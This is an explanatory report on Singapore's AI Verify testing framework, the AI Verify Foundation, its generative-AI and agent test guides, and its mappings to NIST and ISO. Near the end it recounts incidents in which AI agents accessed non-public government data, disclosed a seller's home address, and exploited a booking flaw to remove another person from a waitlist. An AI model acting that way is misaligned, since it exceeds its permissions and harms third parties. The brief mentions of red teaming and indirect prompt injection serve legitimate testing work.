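# Singapore's AI Verify testing framework and the AI Verify Foundation

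## What AI Verify is and how a test works

AI Verify is a voluntary testing scheme from Singapore. An organisation can use it to test its own artificial intelligence (AI) systems against eleven governance principles, such as transparency, safety and fairness, and to produce a report. The scheme has two parts. The AI Verify Testing Framework is a document that sets out the principles and a checklist for each. The AI Verify Toolkit is open-source software that runs statistical tests on a model and combines the results with the completed checklist. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore statutory board, developed both with the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the country's data protection regulator, and released them as a pilot in 2022. IMDA's not-for-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation (the Foundation), now runs the scheme.

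A company that completes an AI Verify test can show customers, business partners or regulators what it measured and which practices it has documents for. It cannot say that it passed, because the test has "no pass or fail", as the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) puts it. When Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information (2022) announced the pilot in *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*, it stated that AI Verify "does not define ethical standards" and does not guarantee that a tested system is free from risk or bias, or completely safe. The test checks the developer's own claims. For example, a bank that claims its lending model treats men and women alike can run a standard test and publish the figure so that readers can judge the claim for themselves.

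Four terms used in checking AI systems are easy to confuse. In self-assessment, the organisation that builds or uses the system tests it, while in third-party testing an independent body does. Certification is an independent body's formal statement that a product, system or organisation meets specified requirements. Accreditation applies to the testing or certifying body, not the AI system, and formally recognises that the body is competent for a stated scope of work.

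AI Verify began as self-assessment, partly for confidentiality. *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site from the time of the pilot, says that self-testing keeps a company's data and models inside its own operating environment. It also predicted that independent testers and certification bodies would be added later.

### From a governance guide to a test

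AI Verify grew out of the Model AI Governance Framework, a voluntary guidance document for private companies that deploy AI. Singapore released the first edition in January 2019 for consultation and trial use, as the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners reported in *IMDA issues press release on new initiatives on AI governance*. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, describes the framework's two guiding principles in *AI Verify*: decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI systems should put human well-being and safety first. Based on these principles, the framework recommends practices for internal governance, the degree of human involvement in decisions, the management of data and models, and communication with the people affected.

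The second edition followed on 21 January 2020 and added material on robustness and reproducibility. It came with a collection of use cases and an Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations, which PDPC and IMDA wrote with the World Economic Forum (PDPC, *Second Edition of Model AI Governance Framework Now Available*, 2020). Companies could use the guide to compare their governance practices with those in the Model Framework.

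That comparison did not measure the AI model itself, and AI Verify was meant to fill this gap. The article on the OECD site calls voluntary self-assessment "a start" and argues that industry would come to need to demonstrate responsible practice objectively, in a way others could verify. The Future of Privacy Forum also describes outside pressure. In February 2020 the European Commission published plans for regulating AI, and the resulting law seemed likely to affect companies outside Europe. PDPC kept its voluntary approach but began to prepare for more oversight of AI.

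IMDA and PDPC launched AI Verify on 25 May 2022 as a "minimum viable product", meaning a version with just enough features for early users to try and criticise. Ten companies, including DBS Bank, Google, Microsoft and Singapore Airlines, had already tested it or given feedback. The pilot version named all eleven principles but could assess only eight. It had no checks for security, for data governance, or for inclusive growth and societal and environmental well-being.

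Those gaps closed within about a year. IMDA made the framework and toolkit open source on 7 June 2023, and the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023), dated the day before, already contains checks under all eleven headings. The latest revision, on 29 May 2025, extends the checklist from "traditional" AI, which classifies or predicts, to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*.

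### From principle to evidence

The framework has four elements, each more concrete than the one before. A principle is a broad quality that an AI system should have. Each principle has one or more outcomes, which are the results the organisation should achieve. Each outcome has one or more processes, which are the steps for achieving it. Each process has evidence, usually a document and occasionally the output of a technical test.

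The first item in the current version, IMDA and the Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI* (2025), illustrates the sequence. The principle is transparency, which the document defines as the ability to provide responsible disclosure to those affected by AI systems, so that they can understand the outcome. The desired outcome is that the organisation finds suitable points in the system's life to tell users and other affected people about the system's purpose, criteria, limitations, impact and risks, where this does not compromise intellectual property, safety or the integrity of the system. The process is to design an in-house policy on communication to consumers that sets out the organisation's principles for transparency, including what to communicate and how. The evidence is the policy document.

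A lender working through this item would write such a policy, or find the one it has, then tick "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and add an explanation if needed. This is a process check, a question about whether an organisation follows a stated practice, answered with documentary evidence. A "Yes" here establishes that a policy exists, but not that it is a good one or that a borrower ever received a clear explanation. Later items come closer to establishing what borrowers were told. One requires correspondence showing that the lender told people it uses AI, and another requires proof that it told them which factors led to a decision. In a self-assessment, nobody outside the lender is required to review this evidence.

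The table lists the number of items under each of the eleven principles. The first column of figures counts every item in the 2025 document, the second counts only those the document marks as applying to generative AI, and the third gives the numbers on the Foundation's web page.

| Principle | What it requires | 2025 document | Of these, for generative AI | Foundation's web page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
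| Transparency | Disclosure that lets affected people understand the outcome | 13 | 13 | 15 |
| Explainability | Ability to assess the factors behind a decision | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeatability / reproducibility | Consistent performance that an independent party can reproduce | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Safety | No harm to humans, particularly physical harm | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Security | Protection of the system and its data from unauthorised access, change or disruption | 14 | 14 | 14 |
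| Robustness | Resilience against attack and unexpected input | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fairness | No unintended and inappropriate discrimination | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| Data governance | Good practice on data quality, origin and compliance | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Accountability | People and structures that answer for the system's proper functioning | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| Human agency and oversight | Human control at the appropriate points | 9 | 9 | 9 |
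| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | Benefit to individuals, society and the planet | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | | 112 | 104 | 106 |

The web page's figures of 17 checks for safety and 1 for explainability are right for generative AI, but the explainability figure is wrong for the framework as a whole. The 2025 document has two explainability items, and one of them, a technical test of which inputs drive a model's predictions, applies only to traditional AI. The web page matches the generative AI count for seven of the eleven principles, so it probably displays that version of the checklist. Its figures for the other four match neither the generative AI count nor the count for the whole framework, and neither source explains why. *AIVT 2.0 Features*, the AI Verify Foundation's documentation for the current toolkit, refers to 85 testable criteria. The 2023 sample report has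 the same number, which suggests that the checklist inside the software predates the 2025 revision. Because the number of checks differs between versions, it is best cited with the version.

The document labels only five of the 112 items as technical testing. The other 107 rely on documents, though some of these are records of tests that the organisation has run by its own methods. The framework has no score, so these counts are not used to weight a result.

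### The technical tests

Technical tests measure a model's behaviour, and the toolkit offers them for three principles: explainability, robustness and fairness. It treats the model as a black box, feeding in data and examining the predictions without inspecting the model's inner workings. IMDA built the toolkit largely by packaging methods researchers already used. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the open-source libraries in the pilot version: SHAP for explainability, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for robustness, and AIF360 and Fairlearn for fairness.

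The AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide* sets out the steps for running a test. The user supplies a saved copy of the model, a test dataset and the "ground truth", meaning the correct answer for each case in that dataset. The user then chooses a test, either on a web page that runs on the organisation's own computer or by typing a command, and the software computes the result. Finally, the user fills in the process checklist, selects a report template and prints the report.

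For explainability, the toolkit uses SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that gives each player in a joint effort its average contribution over every order in which the players could have joined. Suppose a model predicts the risk of default from only loan amount and income, and puts the average applicant's risk at 20% and one applicant's at 40%. Taking account of that applicant's loan amount alone moves the prediction from 20% to 30%, income alone moves it to 24%, and both together move it to 40%. The loan amount therefore adds 10 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, an average of 13. Income adds 4 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, an average of 7. Together, the two shares account for the 20-point difference from the average applicant. The toolkit's report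 charts the size of these shares across all predictions to show which inputs matter most. Two other methods in the current version plot how predictions change as a single input varies.

The robustness test compares a model's accuracy on the original data with its accuracy on an altered copy. The toolkit creates the copy using a technique called a boundary attack. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Robustness Toolbox*, the attack adds a large amount of noise to a data point until the model gets it wrong, then reduces the noise as far as it can while the error persists. The result measures the model's resistance to inputs chosen to fool it, which is a harsher test than everyday typing errors or missing values. Researchers designed the method for images, and the Foundation advises caution in reading the results for tabular data (data in rows and columns). This limits the test's usefulness,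 because much of what banks, insurers and employers would want to test is tabular. For image models, the toolkit has a separate test that applies corruptions such as blur.

The software tests only conventional supervised models, which learn from labelled examples. These models can sort cases into two or more classes or predict a number. They must work on tables or images and be built with one of five common programming libraries (scikit-learn, TensorFlow, PyTorch, XGBoost or LightGBM). According to the AI Verify Foundation's *FAQs*, the model file and the test dataset can each be up to 4 gigabytes. The software can test a credit-scoring model or a medical image classifier that meets these limits, but not a chatbot. The Foundation has separate software for testing generative AI.

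### A fairness test, worked through

The user's choices matter more in the fairness test than in any other. Suppose a bank wants to know whether its loan approval model treats two groups, A and B, equally. The test data contains 100 creditworthy applicants from each group, and the model approves 90 of them in group A and 75 in group B.

A model's true positive rate is the share of creditworthy people it approves, here 90% for group A and 75% for group B. The toolkit's measure for comparing the two rates is true positive rate parity, also commonly called equal opportunity, as Oracle notes in the documentation for its own fairness library. The gap of 15 percentage points is the equal opportunity difference. Creditworthy people in group B are two and a half times as likely to be wrongly refused as those in group A (25% against 10%).

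Whether the report shows this gap depends on the metric the bank selects. Suppose each group also contains 100 applicants who are not creditworthy, and the model wrongly approves 10 of them in group A and 25 in group B. It then approves 100 of the 200 applicants in each group. If the bank instead selects overall approval rates, which the toolkit also offers as a metric, the gap is zero rather than 15 points.

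The AI Verify Foundation acknowledges in its guide to choosing fairness metrics that more than 20 exist and that no model can satisfy all of them at once. The toolkit therefore includes a decision tree of three questions. The user first decides whether fairness in this case means equal representation, few wrong predictions or many correct ones. The user then decides whose treatment matters most, for instance qualified people who should receive an opportunity, and whether the final decision depends heavily on the model. In the guide's example, a model for job applications, the answers are correct predictions, qualified candidates and no heavy dependence, because a human takes part in the decision. These answers lead to true positive rate parity, and a bank that gave the same answers about loans would arrive at the same metric. The guide's table of definitions swaps the false negative rate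 and the false positive rate. It describes the false negative rate as the share of errors among actual negatives, which is the false positive rate.

The quality and size of the data sample also limit the result. The bank can calculate a true positive rate only if it knows who was creditworthy, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. With 100 creditworthy applicants in each group, the 95% margin of error on the 15-point gap is about 10 points either way. The Foundation's FAQs recommend about 100 test cases in all. If those included only 25 creditworthy applicants from each group, the margin at the same approval rates would be about 21 points, which is larger than the gap.

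The toolkit's report shows the 15-point gap, and the bank must decide whether it is acceptable. The AI Verify Foundation's sample report, for an imaginary company's credit-risk model, gives the gaps between two gender groups on two metrics, the largest of them 0.04, and explains that the ideal is close to zero. It makes no recommendation if the company considers the gap "negligible and acceptable". Otherwise, it suggests looking for bias in the dataset, reviewing the model, or correcting the model's output afterwards.

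The rest of the sample follows the same pattern. Its summary page shows three out of three technical tests "successfully run", which means that the software completed them, whether or not the model did well. In the robustness test, accuracy fell from 50% on the original data to 26% on the altered data. The report calls the drop large and suggests ways to reduce it, but does not comment on the starting figure, although random guessing would score 50% on a dataset split evenly between two classes. Gender and race are among the eight inputs in the explainability chart, but the text beneath discusses only how much of the chart the company might share. Of the 85 process checks, the imaginary company answered "Yes" to 32, "No" to 29 and "Not Applicable" to 24. It still receives a complete AI Verify report, with a note beside each "No" about possible risk, which the company must assess for itself.

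### Why there are no thresholds

The 2022 design allowed for pass marks. The Future of Privacy Forum lists "thresholds (where applicable)" among the components of the original framework, meaning recognised values for a given metric, which regulators, industry associations or standards bodies might define. IMDA left that component empty in the pilot because AI technology, its uses and testing methods were all changing quickly. It intended to add values suited to particular contexts later. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches AI Verify to promote transparency and invites organisations to pilot* (2022), one stated aim of the pilot was to begin collecting industry consensus on acceptable performance "in terms of metrics and thresholds". The article on the OECD site also anticipates benchmarks for different industries and uses. It makes sense to vary them, because a 15-point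 gap that is tolerable in a model that recommends films might be unlawful in one that grants mortgages.

The 2025 revision contained no such values, and thresholds were no longer among the framework's elements. Where a limit is unavoidable, the *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI* lets the organisation set it. For repeatability, the output should fall within "the accepted limits of the AI system owner". For fairness in traditional models, the owner chooses the metrics. For the safety of generative AI, people such as the system's owner, the product manager and the risk team decide whether the scores are acceptable for the intended use.

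The 2023 checklist set a numerical limit for repeatability. If a model's outputs followed a normal distribution, differences between repeated runs should fall within 1.96 standard deviations, the range that covers 95% of cases. This limit was a statistical convention and not a judgement about how well a model ought to perform, but it came from the framework rather than the company. The 2025 version replaced it with limits that the company sets itself.

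## The AI Verify Foundation and the testing of generative AI

IMDA launched the AI Verify Foundation on 7 June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT became public. Much of the Foundation's work since then has been on testing generative AI, which the AI Verify Toolkit cannot do. This work began with a policy framework, followed by software, testing guides and trials on applications already in use.

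### The Foundation and its members

The AI Verify Foundation's launch announcement lists seven "premier" members: IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, the AI centre of the Singapore state investor Temasek. By January 2026 the Foundation had more than 200 members, according to IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). The starter kit's examples of premier members are the five US companies from the launch, plus Amazon Web Services, Dell and Resaro, a firm that tests AI systems for others. Newer members listed on the Foundation's home page include the casino operator Resorts World Sentosa.

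IMDA is the Foundation's parent organisation and controls it. The Foundation's mission is to coordinate a community of developers who contribute to testing frameworks, code, standards and best practices, according to the statement at the end of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*. Neither that statement nor the launch announcement names a board, a source of income or any matters on which members vote.

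The visible role of members is therefore to contribute. Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce all commented on the 2024 framework, and Resaro has tested other companies' applications in the Foundation's trials. Some members also had a commercial interest from the start. In IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, IBM said that its AI governance platform supported AI Verify, and Aicadium said that it was committed to developing third-party test labs.

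### The 2024 generative AI framework

IMDA and the Foundation published a draft of the framework for international comment on 16 January 2024 and the final version on 30 May 2024. The framework extends the earlier Model AI Governance Framework to generative AI, which had worsened some existing risks, such as bias, and added new ones, such as copyright infringement and hallucination. A model hallucinates when it produces false statements that sound plausible. The framework has nine parts, called dimensions.

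| Dimension | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Model developers, cloud providers and companies that deploy applications | Divide responsibility according to the control each has, and consider indemnities and insurance for harm that the division does not cover |
| Data | Policymakers and developers | Explain how personal data law applies to training, seek workable answers on copyright, and control the quality of data |
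| Trusted development and deployment | Model developers and companies that deploy applications | Follow common safety practices and disclose them in a standard form, like the label on packaged food |
| Incident reporting | Developers and other organisations that run AI systems | Open channels for reporting weaknesses, fix them, and notify governments or the public of serious incidents |
| Testing and assurance | Companies, industry bodies and governments | Adopt independent testing, agree common standards and build up a pool of qualified testers |
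| Security | Developers | Build protection into every stage of development and create new tools, such as filters for malicious prompts |
| Content provenance | Publishers, content creators and policymakers | Label AI-generated material with watermarks or cryptographic records, and help the public to understand the labels |
| Safety and alignment research | Governments, AI safety institutes and companies | Speed up research on keeping models in line with human intentions, and share the work between countries |
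| AI for public good | Governments, companies and communities | Widen access to AI, improve public services, retrain workers and limit the use of energy and water |

This is a policy framework, whereas AI Verify is a testing instrument. A company cannot test itself against the nine dimensions, because several of them assign work to governments and none includes a checklist or a list of evidence. The IMDA guide makes the same distinction in its list of resources, which describes the 2024 framework as an approach for policymakers and the AI Verify Testing Framework as a checklist for organisations.

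The dimension on testing and assurance matters most for AI Verify because it set the programme that IMDA and the Foundation have followed since. It starts from how developers evaluated generative AI in 2024, which was mainly through benchmarking and red teaming. In benchmarking, developers give a model a fixed set of questions and score the answers. In red teaming, people pose as hostile users and try to make the model misbehave. The AI Verify Foundation judged that both methods "fall far short" of a robust assessment. Most evaluations measured a model's performance, and fewer measured its safety. Developers also tailored many tests to individual models, which made results hard to compare.

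The framework recommends common benchmarks and testing methods, with shared software to make them easier to apply. Standards bodies such as ISO/IEC and IEEE could then turn the more mature tests into formal standards. The framework proposes robustness and fairness as the starting baseline for third-party tests, with reproducibility and data governance as possible additions. In the near term, though, outside testers would use the same benchmarks as the developers, so they could catch false or careless results but would miss whatever the benchmarks leave out.

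The framework treats testers' independence as the key to objective results. It presents third-party testing as a complement to a company's own tests, much as external audits complement internal controls in finance. Few qualified third-party testers existed in 2024, so industry bodies and governments would first have to develop them. An accreditation scheme could eventually follow to check their independence and competence.

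### Why a chatbot is harder to test than a classifier

A loan model gives one of two answers, which the tester can check against a recorded correct answer. A chatbot writes free text, and many different replies to the same question can be correct. Comparing these replies word for word with a reference answer would mark most of them wrong, so the tester needs a way to score meaning.

One method in the IMDA guide is to break a reply into separate factual claims and check each one. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot about refunds, and a full answer would contain eight facts. The chatbot makes five claims, four of them correct. Its precision, the share of its claims that are correct, is four of five, or 80%. Its completeness, the share of the required facts it supplied, is four of eight, or 50%. The shop may care more about precision, since a customer can ask a follow-up question. A lawyer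 who uses a similar tool to find every relevant clause in a contract needs completeness as well.

Testers then need a way to judge thousands of such claims. Human experts are the most reliable judges but are slow and expensive, so testers often use a second large language model (LLM), the kind of text-generating system that powers chatbots. This "LLM-as-a-judge" can handle paraphrase and tone, but it may give different verdicts on different runs or favour longer answers. IMDA advises testers to have experts check a sample of the LLM's verdicts.

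The chatbot's replies can vary even when the question stays the same, so a single run may be misleading. Users can also type anything, including instructions intended to override the chatbot's safeguards. No fixed list of questions can cover all these possibilities, so the guide combines benchmarks with red teaming.

Testing is also difficult because the LLM is only one part of the application. A typical chatbot has filters on its inputs and outputs, standing instructions known as the system prompt, and a store of documents from which it retrieves information before it answers (a technique called retrieval-augmented generation). A fault in any of these parts can spoil the result, but it can also go unnoticed. For example, a chatbot might retrieve the wrong document and still answer correctly because the LLM could answer without the right one, and the fault might appear only on a later question.

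### Project Moonshot and the Starter Kit

The Foundation's software for this work is Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit released in 2024 for testing LLMs and the applications companies build on them. It runs benchmarks and supports red teaming. Each benchmark comes with a metric and a judge. For AILuminate, a set of harmful prompts, the developers chose a judge model that misses fewer unacceptable replies than the alternatives they considered. Users can substitute another judge or write their own criteria, for instance to measure how often an application refuses to answer.

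Moonshot is a tool for running tests, and the Starter Kit, IMDA's voluntary guide, explains which tests to run and how to interpret the results. IMDA released a draft in May 2025 and took comments until 25 June, as The Straits Times reported. The draft covered four risks, which the AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists as hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. More than 60 companies gave feedback. The final version, released in January 2026, added bias in decision-making to the list of risks.

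The guide has three steps. In the first, the organisation identifies which of the five risks matter for its application, decides how much to test for them and sets a threshold for each. In IMDA's example, a medical chatbot for hospital staff needs close testing for inaccuracy and bias, while data leakage may matter less because outsiders cannot use the chatbot. The guide still recommends a simple check for the lesser risks.

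In the second step, the organisation tests the whole application and then its parts. The tests differ by risk:

- For hallucination, testers check whether answers within the application's subject are accurate and whether it declines questions outside that subject.
- For bias, they compare outcomes between groups, as in the toolkit's fairness test, or change one attribute of a person and see whether the decision changes.
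- For undesirable content and data leakage, they record what the application produces or reveals and how much effort it takes to elicit it. They also check whether it refuses harmless requests, since an application that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly safe.
- For adversarial prompts, they try direct attacks by the user and indirect ones, in which the hostile instruction sits in material that the application reads.

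As a rule of thumb, IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one.

In the third step, the organisation compares the results with its thresholds, examines the failures and decides whether to release the application or fix and retest it. The Starter Kit therefore includes a passing mark, which an AI Verify report lacks, but IMDA leaves each organisation to set it. IMDA suggests comparing the application with human performance, similar products, the underlying LLM or an earlier version. For known prompts that seek illegal content, such as terrorist material, the guide allows no failures.

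Litmus, a testing service for Singapore government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default threshold of 95% safe replies, so an agency that ran every prompt could pass with 80 unsafe replies. IMDA adds that one failure on a high-stakes topic, such as advice that could mislead citizens, requires investigation whatever the overall score.

An organisation may also raise or lower its threshold after seeing the results, provided it records the evidence for doing so. This is sensible engineering, but it makes a pass less informative to outsiders. Two chatbots can both reach "baseline safety and reliability" after meeting quite different thresholds, so a customer would need to know each chatbot's threshold as well as whether it passed.

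The set of ready-made tests was also incomplete when the guide came out. IMDA was still developing its benchmarks for Singapore facts, Singapore law and content that is harmful in a Singaporean context. It recommended no ready-made tests for bias or data leakage, because such tests depend too heavily on what the application does and which data it holds. The guide has since gained other uses. The Foundation assesses testing firms against it for accreditation, and Singapore has drawn on it in proposing an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8.

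### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

Much of the advice in the Starter Kit came from a trial that IMDA and the Foundation launched in February 2025. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), 17 organisations that had deployed or built generative AI applications took part, along with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 were in Singapore and the rest in eight other jurisdictions. Some deployers and testers found each other, and the Foundation matched the others. Two applications had two testers each, and one testing firm gave advice without a partner of its own.

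The rules required an outside tester and an application that was live or about to be. The tester had to examine the whole application, not only the LLM inside it, and to run technical tests rather than review paperwork. This differed from AI Verify's process checks, which are self-assessed. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, though seven of those were in beta or open only to a limited group. Twelve were for an organisation's own staff, and 12 had a human in the workflow.

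Each deployer chose the risks that worried it most. The most common was inaccurate or incomplete output, chosen for 15 of the 17 applications, followed by unsafe content and breaches of sector rules or company policy, chosen for nine each. The measures varied with the application. The testers of a tool that screens job candidates compared selection rates by sex and race. One measure for Changi Airport's passenger chatbot was how often it refused questions it should have answered.

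Changi General Hospital's application showed most clearly why intermediate steps need testing as well as the final output. The application summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up checks for each patient. The tester, Softserve, first compared the final output with an expert's answer. It then checked the facts the LLM had extracted from the reports, and ran them through the medical guideline's fixed decision tree to find the correct recommendation. If the final recommendation was wrong, the hospital could tell whether the LLM had misread the report or misapplied the guideline. An overall quality score could also hide a serious error, because a summary of a colonoscopy report that gets the number of polyps wrong may be useless even if the rest is good.

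Test data caused the most trouble. Participants in 13 of the 17 cases had difficulty finding or generating it, and even the hospital, which had historical records, needed experts to annotate them again. In five cases, confidentiality, privacy or security restricted what testers could access, sometimes including the application itself. Testers also struggled to get enough of the experts' time, see inside the application and reproduce results. Almost all used human reviewers, LLM judges or both. The report's table counts human review in 14 cases and LLM judges in 13, but its text reverses the figures.

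Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours testing over two to four weeks, and most used a few hundred test cases, enough to find common faults but not rare ones. If 300 representative prompts produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 1%. At a rate just under that, a busy chatbot could still give many bad replies a day.

Detecting at least one failure with 99.99% confidence, when the failure rate is 0.01%, takes about 92,000 independent prompts. A guest article in the report, by a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, gives the number as about 10,000, and the Starter Kit repeats that figure, but 10,000 prompts give only about a 63% chance of detecting a failure. Only two testers in the pilot, PRISM Eval and Verify AI, ran tens or hundreds of thousands of tests.

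IMDA and the Foundation did not seek access to the test results. This probably made it easier for companies to take part, and it suited a project meant to collect methods. It also means the report contains no failure rates, so it does not show how safe the 17 applications were or whether testing improved them. The pilot also did not measure whether two testers would reach the same verdict on the same application. Changi Airport's chatbot had two testers, but PRISM Eval attacked it while Guardrails AI simulated a wide range of users. Participants asked for standards that would make results from different testers agree.

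The Foundation has continued to pair deployers with testers in the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which was still inviting new participants in November 2026. Under the July 2025 entry criteria, a project had to add something the pilot had not covered, such as AI agents, a new industry or more automation (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). Testing firms had to show technical expertise and know the difference between testing an LLM and testing an application.

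### Testing AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks for a user, such as making a booking, with little supervision. Only three of the pilot's applications used an LLM to direct such work, and when IMDA published the Starter Kit, it left agents for a later edition. Singapore issued separate guidance on deploying agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, in January 2026. It added case studies in May, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*.

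The corresponding test guide, the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability, followed on 14 October 2026. IMDA drew on the Sandbox and consulted government agencies, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the kit's four steps: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and activity logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. The earlier guide also recommended monitoring after release, but as part of its last step.

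The main change is in what testers examine. According to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026), the guide covers the tools an agent used, the information it accessed and the decisions it made along the way. Testers also check whether the agent kept within its permissions and whether the safeguards worked.

IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, cited three recent incidents as reasons for this approach. An experimental OpenAI agent gained access to non-public information in an Australian government system. Meta's Muse agent, handling a sale on Facebook Marketplace in Canada, gave a buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. In Australia, an agent asked to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A tester who checked only whether the user got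 a place could have passed that agent, because the harm to the other customer would appear only in the record of its actions.

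## What the mappings to NIST and ISO establish

A company that has tested an AI system with AI Verify may have one customer who asks about a US framework and another who asks about an international standard. The work for each overlaps. A crosswalk is a table that matches the items of one framework to those of another, so a company that has done the work for one can see which parts of the other it has covered.

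When AI Verify launched in 2022, Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information said that IMDA was working with the US Department of Commerce on compatible governance frameworks. Three crosswalks between AI Verify and other frameworks followed, in October 2023, June 2024 and May 2025. They help a company plan its work, but none of them shows that completing AI Verify is enough to meet the other framework.

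### The NIST and ISO documents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, issued its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. It is voluntary and applies to any industry. Its recommendations fall under four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, roles and culture. Under Map, the organisation establishes what an AI system is for and whom it could affect. Under Measure, it analyses and tracks the risks, and under Manage, it decides which of them to act on and with what resources. The functions are divided into 19 numbered categories, such as Govern 4. In 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which suggests actions for the particular risks of generative AI.

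ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management system standard. It sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work, not for how well a model performs, and independent bodies can certify organisations to it. Its main clauses are compulsory and cover areas such as leadership, risk assessment, internal audit and management review. Annex A adds 38 controls in nine groups, numbered A.2 to A.10. The organisation chooses the controls its risks call for and must justify leaving any out.

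### One check, many matches

IMDA and NIST developed the 2023 crosswalk together. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk* notes that the matching is not one-to-one and gives accountability check 9.1.1 as its example.

Under Accountability 9.1, an organisation was to establish clear roles and responsibilities for its use of AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Crosswalk Combined with Description from AI Verify Process Checklist* (2024) describes process 9.1.1 as adapting existing structures, lines of communication and rules, or creating new ones. The table from NIST (2023) maps this process to both Govern 4, on a culture that considers and communicates AI risk, and Govern 5, on engagement with relevant people and organisations. The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* to ISO/IEC 42001 maps the whole of 9.1 to control group A.3, on internal organisation.

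The mapping is many-to-many. All or part of 9.1 is matched to 10 of the 19 NIST categories, and Govern 4 is matched to processes under four AI Verify principles, including every fairness process in the checklist at the time. A company that has completed 9.1.1 has therefore done something relevant to Govern 4, but the table doesn't show how much remains.

Some matches are also loose. Govern 5 is partly about feedback from people outside the team that built the system, but a company could reorganise its internal reporting lines without consulting any of them. Other checks matched to Govern 5 are closer to its purpose, such as consulting end users early and asking affected communities what they consider fair.

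A company also cannot safely chain one crosswalk to another, because each match means only that two items share some subject matter, and items two matches apart may share none. NIST hosts a separate table, made by Microsoft, that matches the AI RMF to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. For Govern 4 and Govern 5, it lists guidance on 17 controls, none of them in A.3, where the Foundation places the same AI Verify check. Chaining does work through Govern 2, on accountability structures, which both tables connect to roles and responsibilities.

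The 2025 crosswalk, which IMDA provided and NIST (2025) published, is much more detailed. It lists at least one AI Verify process for each of the 212 actions in the Generative AI Profile. The 2025 revision of AI Verify had made this easier by adopting some of NIST's language. For example, outcome 4.10, on documenting how tests were designed and whether they measure what they should, repeats NIST's Map 2.3 almost word for word. The crosswalk matches this outcome to all five actions under Map 2.3.

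One AI Verify process, 9.10.1, maps to 19 NIST actions. It covers feedback from people involved with the AI system, before and after release. The process has only one set of boxes to tick, so a company that ticked "Yes" would have to go back to its documents to find out which of the 19 actions it had taken.

The 2025 table also has gaps in the other direction. It uses none of the ten reproducibility checks that apply to generative AI, so a company that began with NIST's profile would get no help with them.

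### Where the technical tests went

The 2023 crosswalk maps AI Verify's process checks, but not its technical tests, to NIST's AI RMF. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the tests were left out because the AI RMF has no equivalent testing toolkit.

The test results can still be useful under the AI RMF. NIST's suggestions for Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, include comparing error rates between groups, with the equal opportunity difference as one possible metric. The bank in the earlier example could therefore use its 15-point gap as evidence that it had evaluated fairness, although neither framework sets a limit for such a gap.

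The 2025 crosswalk does include technical tests, mapping all three that apply to generative AI (safety, robustness and fairness) to a total of 11 actions under Measure. This was possible because NIST's profile suggests specific kinds of testing, which AI Verify's benchmarking and red teaming can help carry out.

NIST has also moved further into testing since 2023. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, August 2026) describes TEVV-Athlon, NIST's draft framework for evaluating AI systems. Marks warns leaders who rely on checklists that they can complete a process without understanding the evaluation. The same warning applies to reading a crosswalk.

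### Matching topics and demonstrating conformity

To show that it conforms to a standard, an organisation needs evidence that it meets each requirement. The crosswalks do not deal with evidence.

Suppose the bank's procedure manual names the people responsible for its lending model. That is enough to satisfy the AI Verify check on roles, which the ISO crosswalk links to A.3. An ISO auditor would probably want to see the manual, but would also need to know whether the bank had assigned responsibilities for all the AI within its management system, and whether the people named were carrying them out. A.3 also has a separate control on reporting concerns, and the bank could have a clear list of roles without giving staff any way to raise a problem.

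The larger gap is that the ISO crosswalk covers only Annex A and omits the standard's main clauses, which are compulsory. AI Verify's checks cover some of the same subjects as those clauses, such as risk assessment and staff training. But no item in the 2025 framework requires an internal audit of the management system or a review of it by top management, so a company could answer "Yes" to every check and still lack things that ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

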